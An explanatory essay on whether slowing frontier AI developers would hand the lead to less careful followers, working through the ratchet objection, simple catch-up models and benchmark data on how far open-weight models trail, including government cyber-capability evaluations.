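# Would slowing the leading AI developers hand the lead to less careful ones?

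## The objection, the reply and what the reply assumes

Several of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems believe that AI could do catastrophic harm. Critics ask why these companies do not slow down. The usual answer is that if one did, its competitors would carry on, and the lead would pass to a company that takes the dangers less seriously. Whether that answer is right depends largely on how closely the other developers follow, how they catch up, and how a company uses its time while it is ahead.

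The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached so far. The leaders are the developers at the frontier, currently closed US companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They let customers use their models over the internet but don't release the weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Every other developer is a follower. The followers that matter most here are the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and its developer can't recall it.

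The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after a leader has reached it. It is also the leader's lead. When Z.ai released its GLM 5, the newsletter Interconnects AI put the lag for open models at about six months. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps keep the lag short. A follower sends a leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the leader's capability without repeating the research. Safeguards are the tests, refusals, monitoring and security a developer uses to limit the harm its models can do.

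### The ratchet objection

The ratchet objection is that a careful company that pushes the frontier forward to stay ahead cannot keep the advance to itself, so each step it takes raises the level that followers, and open models, later reach. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one frontier lab completes promising research, trains an impressive model and releases it. Other labs then work out the key advances, replicate them and close the gap.

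In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI says a developer with less computing power can gain ground in three ways: by making its own discoveries, copying the leaders' ideas, or learning from the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Labs can copy ideas quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other labs produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models handle text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computing power a follower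 needs several-fold.

Other developers can match the leader's capabilities without adopting its safeguards. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic pointed out that it is very difficult to put guardrails on such models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. At its strongest, the objection is that a careful leader's safeguards protect the world from a given level of capability only until open-weight models reach that level. After that, anyone can use the capability with whatever safeguards they choose to keep, and they can do so earlier than if the leader had held back.

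Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes much of this. Under Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, the company publishes safety methods and sets an example, which competitors copy to attract staff and customers. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he writes that the strategy works better from the front, because the leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension well on the whole, and says it has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His admission is about speed in general, but it makes up most of the objection when combined with his remark, in Anthropic's July statement, that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier.

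The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then, he argued, stand still by definition. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the proposal on his blog and dates it to June (Willison, 2026). Howard does not himself want AI to slow down, but argued that a lab that does should start with itself. The frontier would stand still only until another developer built a better model than the one the leader had set aside, and the reply to the objection starts from that possibility.

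### The reply and its history

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked on Astral Codex Ten why people who fear AI do not campaign against AI companies in the way environmentalists campaign against oil companies. He answered that shaming the companies would most hurt those most capable of feeling shame, which at that time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would go to the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. Using dates he said he had made up, he asked whether we would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

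Alexander also argued that a lead was worth having because a single team that was clearly ahead could study safety at its own pace and wait to deploy anything until it was confident that it would work. He acknowledged that people worried about AI had helped found DeepMind and then OpenAI, and he thought OpenAI's creation probably started a race between the two. Anthropic began when safety researchers left OpenAI. Critics could cite the same history as an example of the ratchet.

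The argument came up again in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Writing in TIME that year, Katja Grace, who had surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks, rejected the argument that if a safer lab pauses, the future might end up in the hands of a more reckless one, for example in China. She compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because Bob might, and he expects to sprint more carefully than Bob. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he thought a pause made little sense at the time for a different reason. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones, so it was unclear what a developer would do with the extra time. He now considers that problem solved, since current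 models give researchers plenty to study.

The reply has since become policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Governments make the same argument about rival countries. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People who use the reply can also have it used against them. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that frontier companies slow down together, Leavy (2026) responded in the magazine UnHerd with a column headed *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

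### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the reply looks like this:

1. Followers keep advancing if the leaders slow down.
2. One of the followers takes the lead soon enough to matter.
3. That developer is less careful than the present leaders, and this makes the outcome worse.
4. The present leaders use their lead for safety.

*Conclusion:* careful leaders should not slow down, and should race to stay ahead.

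The conclusion combines claims that need different amounts of support. People often make a weaker claim in its place, that slowing alone achieves little. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to back an international framework, on the ground that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one lab from slowing by itself. Anthropic's June 2026 report held that a meaningful pause would take several well-resourced labs in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. These statements concern unilateral slowing, where one developer or one country's developers slow down regardless of what others do. They are arguments for joint slowing, by agreement or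 by law, and they require only that followers keep advancing. A company could accept them and still slow down, since a precaution can have little effect without doing harm.

Even this first premise is a matter of degree, because a leader's speed can affect how fast its followers go. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab cuts its capability research to the share that all the labs would choose together, its rivals slow down too, though not as far. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about states. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races, and that its own racing makes that more likely.

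To show that slowing does actual *harm*, the reply needs premises 1 to 3. If followers kept advancing but took ten years to pass the present leaders, a leader that slowed would have given the world more time with little loss of safety. If the new leader was just as careful as the old one, the change would matter more to shareholders than to everyone else. Premise 3 also assumes that a careless developer does more damage in first place than it would a few months behind. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case, the usual reason for assuming this is that whoever first controls AGI, meaning AI as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority large enough to dominate everyone else. They note that if AGI confers no such advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers may catch up.

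The harm also has to outweigh any benefit from the delay. Alexander allowed for such a benefit, writing that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might bring alignment methods (ways of making an AI act as its makers intend) so thorough that even sceptics would pay attention. This stage of the argument does not depend on premise 4. A leader that had used none of its lead for safety work might still have better safeguards than the company behind it, and the world would then be worse off if that company took the lead.

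Showing that *racing* is good requires all four premises. Racing means pushing the frontier forward as fast as possible to keep or widen a lead. It has drawbacks that merely declining to slow down does not: it brings dangerous capabilities forward for everyone, and through the ratchet it lifts the followers as well. Spending the lead might make up for these drawbacks. That means using the time or resources gained by being ahead on safety, and accepting a smaller lead as a result. If nobody spends the lead, racing only makes everything happen sooner. Amodei himself rejects the simple argument for racing, writing that the Race to the Top is not a matter of hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

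Even a company willing to use its lead for safety gains nothing by winning if it has no way to make its AI safe enough. This was the central point of Grace's earlier answer to Alexander, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She used a small game to show how the danger changes the incentives. Two players each choose whether to build. Each player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Both players are then better off building whatever the other does, which is the classic arms race. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that any building destroys ten units for both players. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, while a player who holds back loses nothing if the other does too. If the other player builds, a player loses an average of six units by joining in and ten by holding back, so the best policy is to do whatever the other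 player does.

If Grace's payoffs are recalculated for other levels of danger, building is the better choice below a 45 percent chance of disaster and the worse choice above 90 percent, whatever the other player does. The exact figures mean little because she invented the stakes, and the game treats both players as equally careful, which premise 3 denies. Still, the game shows that "they will build it anyway" is a reason to build only for someone who thinks the chance of disaster is below some threshold.

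In a second model, Grace drops the assumption that the two sides are equal. The opponent puts everything into speed and is more likely to misuse a victory, and an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. Even against this opponent, the player does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because Grace assumed that half the benefit of that work would reach the opponent. Her friends objected that the other side might not use the research, and the result could well change if the share that reached the opponent were low enough. But Amodei's Race to the Top depends on the same kind of sharing, and he says in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a careful developer can do some good from second place, and the case for racing has to rest on how much more good it would do from first.

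### How capable the followers are, and who is first

The ratchet objection and the reply can both be true, though people often treat them as incompatible. The objection is about how capable the followers are at a given date, and the reply is about which developer is in front.

Alexander's invented dates show how both can be true, if we also assume that Facebook can follow OpenAI's lead within six months. If OpenAI continues and builds superintelligence in 2040, Facebook has something similar by the middle of that year. If OpenAI stops, Facebook gets there first, in 2044. A critic can then truthfully say that OpenAI's racing gives a less careful company superintelligence three and a half years early, while OpenAI can truthfully say that stopping would have given that company the lead.

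Which of these matters more depends on the danger one has in mind. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government builds AI more powerful than anything in the US and uses it for military superiority or repression. That concern is about who is first, and he says himself that it doesn't depend on whether the models are open-weight. His secondary concern is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves are badly aligned. The risk of misuse depends on how capable the models available to attackers are and hardly at all on the order of the developers, so the ratchet objection has force there. Someone who reversed Amodei's ranking could accept every fact he cites and still want the leaders to slow down.

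The two questions are partly linked, because a follower that has come close is better placed to pass. Parker Whitfill suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that if each model does most of the work of building the next, a fast follower could take the leader's newest model, use it to train a better one, and come out ahead having spent far less on research. A leader can try to prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use, though thieves might still steal the weights. Otherwise, copying and distillation mainly help a follower catch up. According to Epoch AI's analysis, only a developer's own innovations give it a chance of overtaking the frontier.

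The objection and the reply cannot both be very strong, because both depend on the same unknown: how fast a follower improves when it can learn nothing more from the leader. If followers owe most of their progress to the leaders, then the leaders' advances help them a great deal, as the critics say, but followers will also slow down when the leaders do, because there is less left to copy. If followers would advance just as fast by themselves, a leader that slows will soon lose its place, but its earlier advances cannot have helped them much.

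## What happens to a follower when the leader slows: a worked model

If we knew a follower's self-sustained rate, meaning how fast it improves by itself, we could work out how much a slowdown by the leader would hold it back and whether it would take the lead. The small model here shows how, as a made-up illustration and not a forecast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) develops a much fuller model of the same form.

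### Own research and copying

Suppose the leader's capability rises by *g* points a year on some scale. The follower's own research adds *a* points a year to its capability, which is its self-sustained rate. While it is behind, the follower also learns from the leader by distilling its models, copying its ideas or hiring its staff. This adds *k* times the gap in points between them each year, since the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows and nothing once it closes.

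The follower therefore improves at *a* + *k* × gap, and the gap itself changes each year by

*g* − *a* − *k* × gap.

A small gap widens, because the follower has little to copy, and a large one narrows. The gap settles where both developers move at the same speed:

steady gap = (*g* − *a*) / *k*.

A follower can thus stay a constant distance behind the leader for years, even if it would progress much more slowly on its own.

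When the leader slows, its new rate replaces *g*. If the new rate is still above *a*, the follower's self-sustained rate, the steady gap is smaller but positive, so the follower draws closer but stays behind. If the two rates are equal, the gap shrinks towards zero without ever closing. If the new rate is below *a*, the steady gap is negative and the follower overtakes. Gan proves the same threshold for overtaking.

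The threshold does not depend on *k*. Copying determines how close a follower gets and how quickly, but it can't put the follower ahead, since there is nothing to copy once the two are level. The website Lawfare gives an example of a follower that copied the leader and then overtook it. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead. The published paper could bring OpenAI level with Google, but OpenAI had to make further advances itself to get ahead.

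### The model with figures from May 2026

Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leader gains 8 points every four months, it gains 24 a year, so *g* = 24.

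We can't work out *a* from the 8-point gap alone, because many pairs of *a* and *k* satisfy (24 − *a*) / *k* = 8. A follower that copies everything and one that does half the work itself can trail by the same distance, and they behave differently only when the leader slows.

A follower with no self-sustained progress (*a* = 0, *k* = 3) never overtakes the leader. If the leader stops, the gap halves about every three months but never closes.

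Now take a follower that would manage 12 points a year alone, half the leader's present pace. Then *k* = 1.5. If the leader slows to 12 points a year, the follower catches up ever more closely but never passes. If the leader slows to 6, the steady gap becomes (6 − 12) / 1.5 = −4. The gap starts at 8 and moves towards −4, and after *t* years it is

−4 + 12*e*^(−1.5*t*),

which reaches zero after 0.73 years. The follower passes the leader after about nine months. If the leader stops altogether, the same calculation gives about five and a half months. From then on the follower has nobody ahead to copy, and continues at 12 points a year.

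The table shows where everyone stands after one year, in points above the leader's starting level. The follower starts at −8.

| Leader's rate (points a year) | Leader after one year | Follower if *a* = 0 | Follower if *a* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (no slowing) | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 12 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 7.6 (now ahead) |
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 6.5 (now ahead) |

Slowing the leader lowers the follower's level in every case, including the two in which the leader loses first place. If the leader stops and *a* = 12, the follower takes first place with 6.5 points. Without the slowdown, it would have been second with 16. The best AI anywhere is therefore at 6.5 points instead of 24. This outcome is better for people who mainly fear misuse of open-weight models, though perhaps not for those who mainly care who is first.

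When *a* = 12, most of the reduction in the follower's level comes from slowing that still leaves the leader in front. Halving the leader's rate lowers the follower's level by 5.8 points. Stopping completely lowers it by only another 3.7, because once the follower is in front, the former leader's speed no longer affects it. A leader that wanted to hold followers back without losing the lead would do best to slow to just above their self-sustained rate.

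Many proposed safety measures would stay far above that threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation might add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training runs, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power over China to about 9.8-fold. Even if a 2 percent rise in cost slowed the leader by 2 percent, the steady gap with *a* = 12 would shrink only from 8 points to 7.7.

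### Stopping for good and stopping for a while

A complete and permanent stop is the hardest case for those who want the leader to slow, because any follower making some progress of its own eventually passes a leader that stands still. How long this takes depends on the lag and on the ratio of *a* to *g*. A follower that can sustain half the leader's former pace passes it after about 1.4 times the lag, and one that can sustain a fifth passes it after about twice the lag. With a lag of four months, a follower that can sustain only 6 percent of that pace would still pass the leader within a year. It would then advance the frontier by less than 1.5 points a year, so the world would have gained a great deal of time even though the leader had been overtaken.

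Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Gan uses the lead and the catch-up time to infer how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, had suggested a US lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve months if the US stopped. With a six-month lead, Gan's full model implies that 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader. That share is inferred rather than measured, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. In a simpler version of the model, it is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

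A short pause is much safer than a permanent stop. If the leader stops for three months and *a* = 12, the gap falls from 8 points to 3. The leader is still ahead when it resumes its old pace, the gap widens back towards 8, and both developers then reach each level about three months later than they would have without the pause. If the leader stops for a year, the follower passes it after five and a half months and is 6.5 points ahead when the leader resumes. If the leader can return to 24 points a year at once, it regains first place about six and a half months later, after the follower has led for about 13 months.

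In a longer version of this scenario in Gan's simulation, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower secretly carries on and overtakes it. The leader still comes first to the final milestone, an AI that outperforms top human experts at everything, because the follower loses its main source of progress once it is in front and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. Whether a temporary loss of the lead matters depends on what the follower could do while ahead.

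A leader that has lost first place can also copy, which the simple model leaves out. Epoch AI points out that labs with more computing power can learn from labs with less, especially those that publish their models. Suppose the former leader keeps its own research at 6 points a year and copies as effectively as the follower once did. It then settles 4 points, or four months, behind a new leader moving at 12 points a year.

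### If the leaders are moving more slowly than 24 points a year

The figure of 24 points a year is probably too high. It assumes a lag of four months, for which Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months, which implies 16 points a year. In a separate analysis with data to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

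These corrections lengthen the times without changing the pattern. The gap is still 8 points, and the follower's self-sustained rate is again half the leader's original rate. If the leader stops, the follower now takes about eight months to pass it if the leader had been gaining 16 points a year, and nine and a half months if it had been gaining 14. The threshold is still half the leader's original speed.

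A harder problem is that a gap measured in points depends on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses theoretical work on measures with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On these measures, a cheap model and an expensive one converge in the long run only because both approach the limit. The weaker model would seem to be copying the stronger one even if it had learned nothing from it. The same model is ahead on any sensible scale, so conclusions about who is first are safer than the exact numbers in the table.

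The model also treats any catching up that gets easier as the gap widens as copying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses data from LM Arena and OpenRouter, which record how users compare and choose models, and finds that developers improve more in the categories where they lag their competitors. That fits the term *k* × gap. But in the paper's theory the cause can be diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more effort than the last, so a developer that is behind has easier improvements left to make. A follower would keep that advantage if the leader stopped. To that extent, the follower's true self-sustained rate is higher than a simple reading of *k* suggests, and the leader has less room to slow.

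### A follower whose own AI speeds up its research

The self-sustained rate may rise over time, because developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, and a follower that has caught up part of the way has better tools for the rest. Suppose *a* starts at 12 points a year and doubles every year, while the leader slows to a steady 18. The follower's own rate reaches 18 after seven months, and the follower passes the leader after about 14 months, even though the leader would stay ahead by the simple rule, since 18 is above 12.

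The leader can also use AI to speed up its research, and its AI is better. Epoch AI expects that frontier companies will be able to run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the difference in computing power stays the same. In Gan's model, both sides speed up as their AI improves. When the follower catches up, both have equally capable AI, so neither gains an advantage from it and the outcome depends on how much computing power each puts into research. Against Gan's rather weak follower, a leader that normally uses half its computing power for capability research could cut that share to 0.86 percent and stay ahead, provided that both sides' computing power grows equally fast.

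How the leader slows therefore matters. A leader that devotes a smaller share of its resources to research still benefits as AI makes research more productive, but one that caps its rate of progress gives up that benefit while the follower keeps it. Gan finds that a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the leader most near the end, lets the follower nearly catch up just when the systems are most capable.

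The size of these effects is very uncertain. In a report on pacing AI, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, concluded that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it and others understand less well how much this will speed up capabilities. A large enough effect could also invalidate the assumption that copying stops at the leader's level. In Whitfill's scenario, for example, a follower uses the leader's newest model to train a better one.

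### Slower releases without slower research

A leader can slow its releases without slowing its internal research. A follower can distil only models it can use, so its copying then depends on the gap to the best *released* model. Suppose the leader's internal models improve by 24 points a year but its releases improve by only 12. With *a* = 12, the follower reaches 10.2 points after a year, the same as if the leader had slowed its research. The leader's internal models are at 24, so its real lead has grown from 8 points to almost 14.

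In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. *America First*, an essay written soon afterwards, suggests something similar for US developers as a group. It argues that if Chinese progress depends on public US models, slowing those models might slow progress everywhere without a treaty, and internal progress need not slow nearly as much. The author admits that this is speculation and asks for a new measurement of how much of each non-US release derives from the public capabilities of US models. In the worked model, this is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying, which is 100 percent when *a* = 0 and 50 percent when *a* = 12. Measuring it would resolve most of the uncertainty left by the 8-point gap.

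If the leader withholds its models, followers can still gain from its work in other ways, such as through theft and researchers who talk or change jobs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) counts stolen algorithms and models among the things Chinese companies gain from US progress, and argues that slowing US research would leave them with less worth stealing. Slower releases weaken the ratchet objection, since less reaches the followers, but the leader still advances its own frontier as fast as before. They would therefore not leave less to steal or reduce any danger from the models a developer uses internally.

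If leaders already hold back their best models, as Epoch AI says they sometimes do, the true gap is wider than 8 points. The public might then see a follower match the best model on sale while the leader's unreleased models are still well ahead.

Measures that make copying harder lower *k*, and measures that deprive followers of computing power lower *a*. Anthropic credits US export controls on chips with part of the democracies' lead in computing power. If *a* starts at 12 and *k* at 1.5, halving *k* eventually widens the lead from four months to eight, and halving *a* widens it to six. In either case, a follower would need about eleven months to pass a leader that stopped. But halving *a* also lowers the speed the leader must maintain to stay in front permanently, from 12 points a year to 6. Halving *k* does not change that speed.

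### Several leaders

So far the leader has been a single developer. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.3. If Anthropic alone had stopped at that point, OpenAI would probably have taken first place within weeks, well before any Chinese company could. Followers would have kept learning from OpenAI and ended the year close to the 16 points in the table's first row.

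This weakens both sides of the argument when it is about a single company. If that company races, it adds little to what followers will have, because another leader would have reached the same capabilities shortly afterwards. If it slows, it gives up first place to a developer much like itself, so opponents of slowing have to show that this developer is less careful. The leaders also learn from one another, so one company's slowdown may slow the others, but nobody knows by how much.

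The table describes what would happen if all the leaders slowed together, for instance under a US law. The followers would then be mostly Chinese companies, and *a* would be their self-sustained rate.

### Investment that responds to the leader

In the model, followers spend the same on research whatever the leader does. Gan makes a similar assumption about the growth of computing power and lists it as a limitation. In practice, a slowdown could raise or lower followers' investment.

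A follower's self-sustained rate could fall when the leader slows. Epoch AI compares AI breakthroughs to the four-minute mile, because once one lab succeeds, the others know it can be done and work hard to repeat it. With fewer breakthroughs to repeat and less fear of falling behind, followers might spend less. In the extreme case, a follower's self-sustained rate would always be a fixed fraction of the leader's, say half, and no slowdown short of a complete stop could put the follower ahead. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also suggests that followers would slow when the leader does.

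It could also rise, because a follower that sees a chance of winning has more reason to try. In Raman and colleagues' theory, developers invest to win comparisons with rival models. Under the standard formula for the odds of winning, a small improvement raises those odds most when two models are level, so a follower's incentive to invest grows as it closes in. Customers and investors might also leave a leader that had stopped improving. Followers have room to spend more. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

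Such a change could reverse the result in the table. If a slowdown raised the follower's self-sustained rate from 12 points a year to 18, then after about nine months the follower would pass a leader that had slowed to 12.

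## Whether another developer would take the lead

### Who is next in line

Three US companies took turns at or near the top in the autumn of 2026. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. In the first week of November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 60 (Souissi, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had gained five points with GPT-6.2 Astra to come second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark covering fields such as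 chip design, biology and law.

The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on the same version of the Intelligence Index. If any one of the three companies had stopped that autumn, one of the other two would have led by its next release, and Moonshot would still have been at least a dozen points behind.

Even when one company has a larger lead, the nearest rival tends to be American. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI later found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, a difference that several of the early tests had been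 too easy to show. Anthropic's lead was therefore bigger than it first looked, but OpenAI was still its closest rival.

The next leader is harder to predict if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all slowed by private agreement. In Epoch AI's May data, Meta's best model scored 155.1 on the general capability index, about a point below Anthropic's best public model and 3.5 points above Moonshot's. Two months later, a preliminary score for Kimi K3 put Moonshot ahead of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*. Google has since moved well ahead of Moonshot again. An agreement among the top three could put Meta, SpaceX or a Chinese company in the lead. A Chinese company becomes the likely successor only if the slowdown covers every US developer, as a US law could.

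Slowing would therefore put China or open-weight models in the lead only if all the leading US developers slowed and China did not. The rest of this section is about that case.

### How far open-weight models trail

A follower's lag behind the best AI models can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the best models were as capable as the follower's are now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to match today's best models, which is a forecast. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and points out that people who quote a gap usually mean the backward-looking one.

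All the figures in the table describe the past. Epoch AI's figures come from the list in its *Open-weight models*. The others come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

| Published | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
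|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
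| December 2026 | Three new simulated attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months | AISI |

The last figure comes from the release dates. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well, in October and published its weights in November.

Epoch AI's general index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how steeply scores on it rise with capability. It then finds the level of capability that best accounts for each model's results, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) describe the gap between open and closed models as slightly larger in May than in October. It went from about 7 index points to 8, but Tech Jack Solutions reported a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 for the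 May figure, so the change may be noise.

For its July estimate, AISI first gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI then tested the models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

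Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month, and Fortune (2026) called it a "Mythos-level model" that had arrived months ahead of schedule. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published a week later by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3 was well behind the top US models. The testers asked the models to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, the most serious result in such a test, while the top US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached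 step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the top US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare capability alone.

K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3, and AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It performed about as well as Mythos 5. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on one network K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Neither model finished the hardest network. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before release (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so the test may understate what the company can build.

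The July and December results used different comparisons, so they don't show that the US lead collapsed between those months. In July the testers compared K3 with the best US models of that month. In December AISI compared K3.1 Pro with a US model from June, which was no longer Anthropic's best. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" and that the hacking ability of models anyone can download has risen. This is what the ratchet objection predicts, and it also supports the first premise, at least while there are leaders to follow.

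Future lags have been harder to predict. In July scaling01 extended Moonshot's trend on Epoch AI's index and estimated that the company would match Mythos Preview around 23 December, eight and a half months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot seems to have been quicker, at least in hacking, where it released a model comparable to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, after six and a half months.

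### Why the true gap is probably larger

When K3.1 Pro was released, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version in which 60 percent of the score comes from tests whose questions or answers are private. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed.

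Public tests can overstate a model's ability because its developer may have trained it, accidentally or deliberately, on the test questions or on many similar ones. Any developer can do this, but the drop suggests that Moonshot's scores benefited more than its US rivals' did. The use of private questions may not explain the whole drop, because Artificial Analysis also removed three tests, added two and made others harder. K3.1 Pro may simply be weaker at the scientific and coding work that now counts for more. In either case, it is further behind than its October score suggested, though nobody has converted the 12 points into months.

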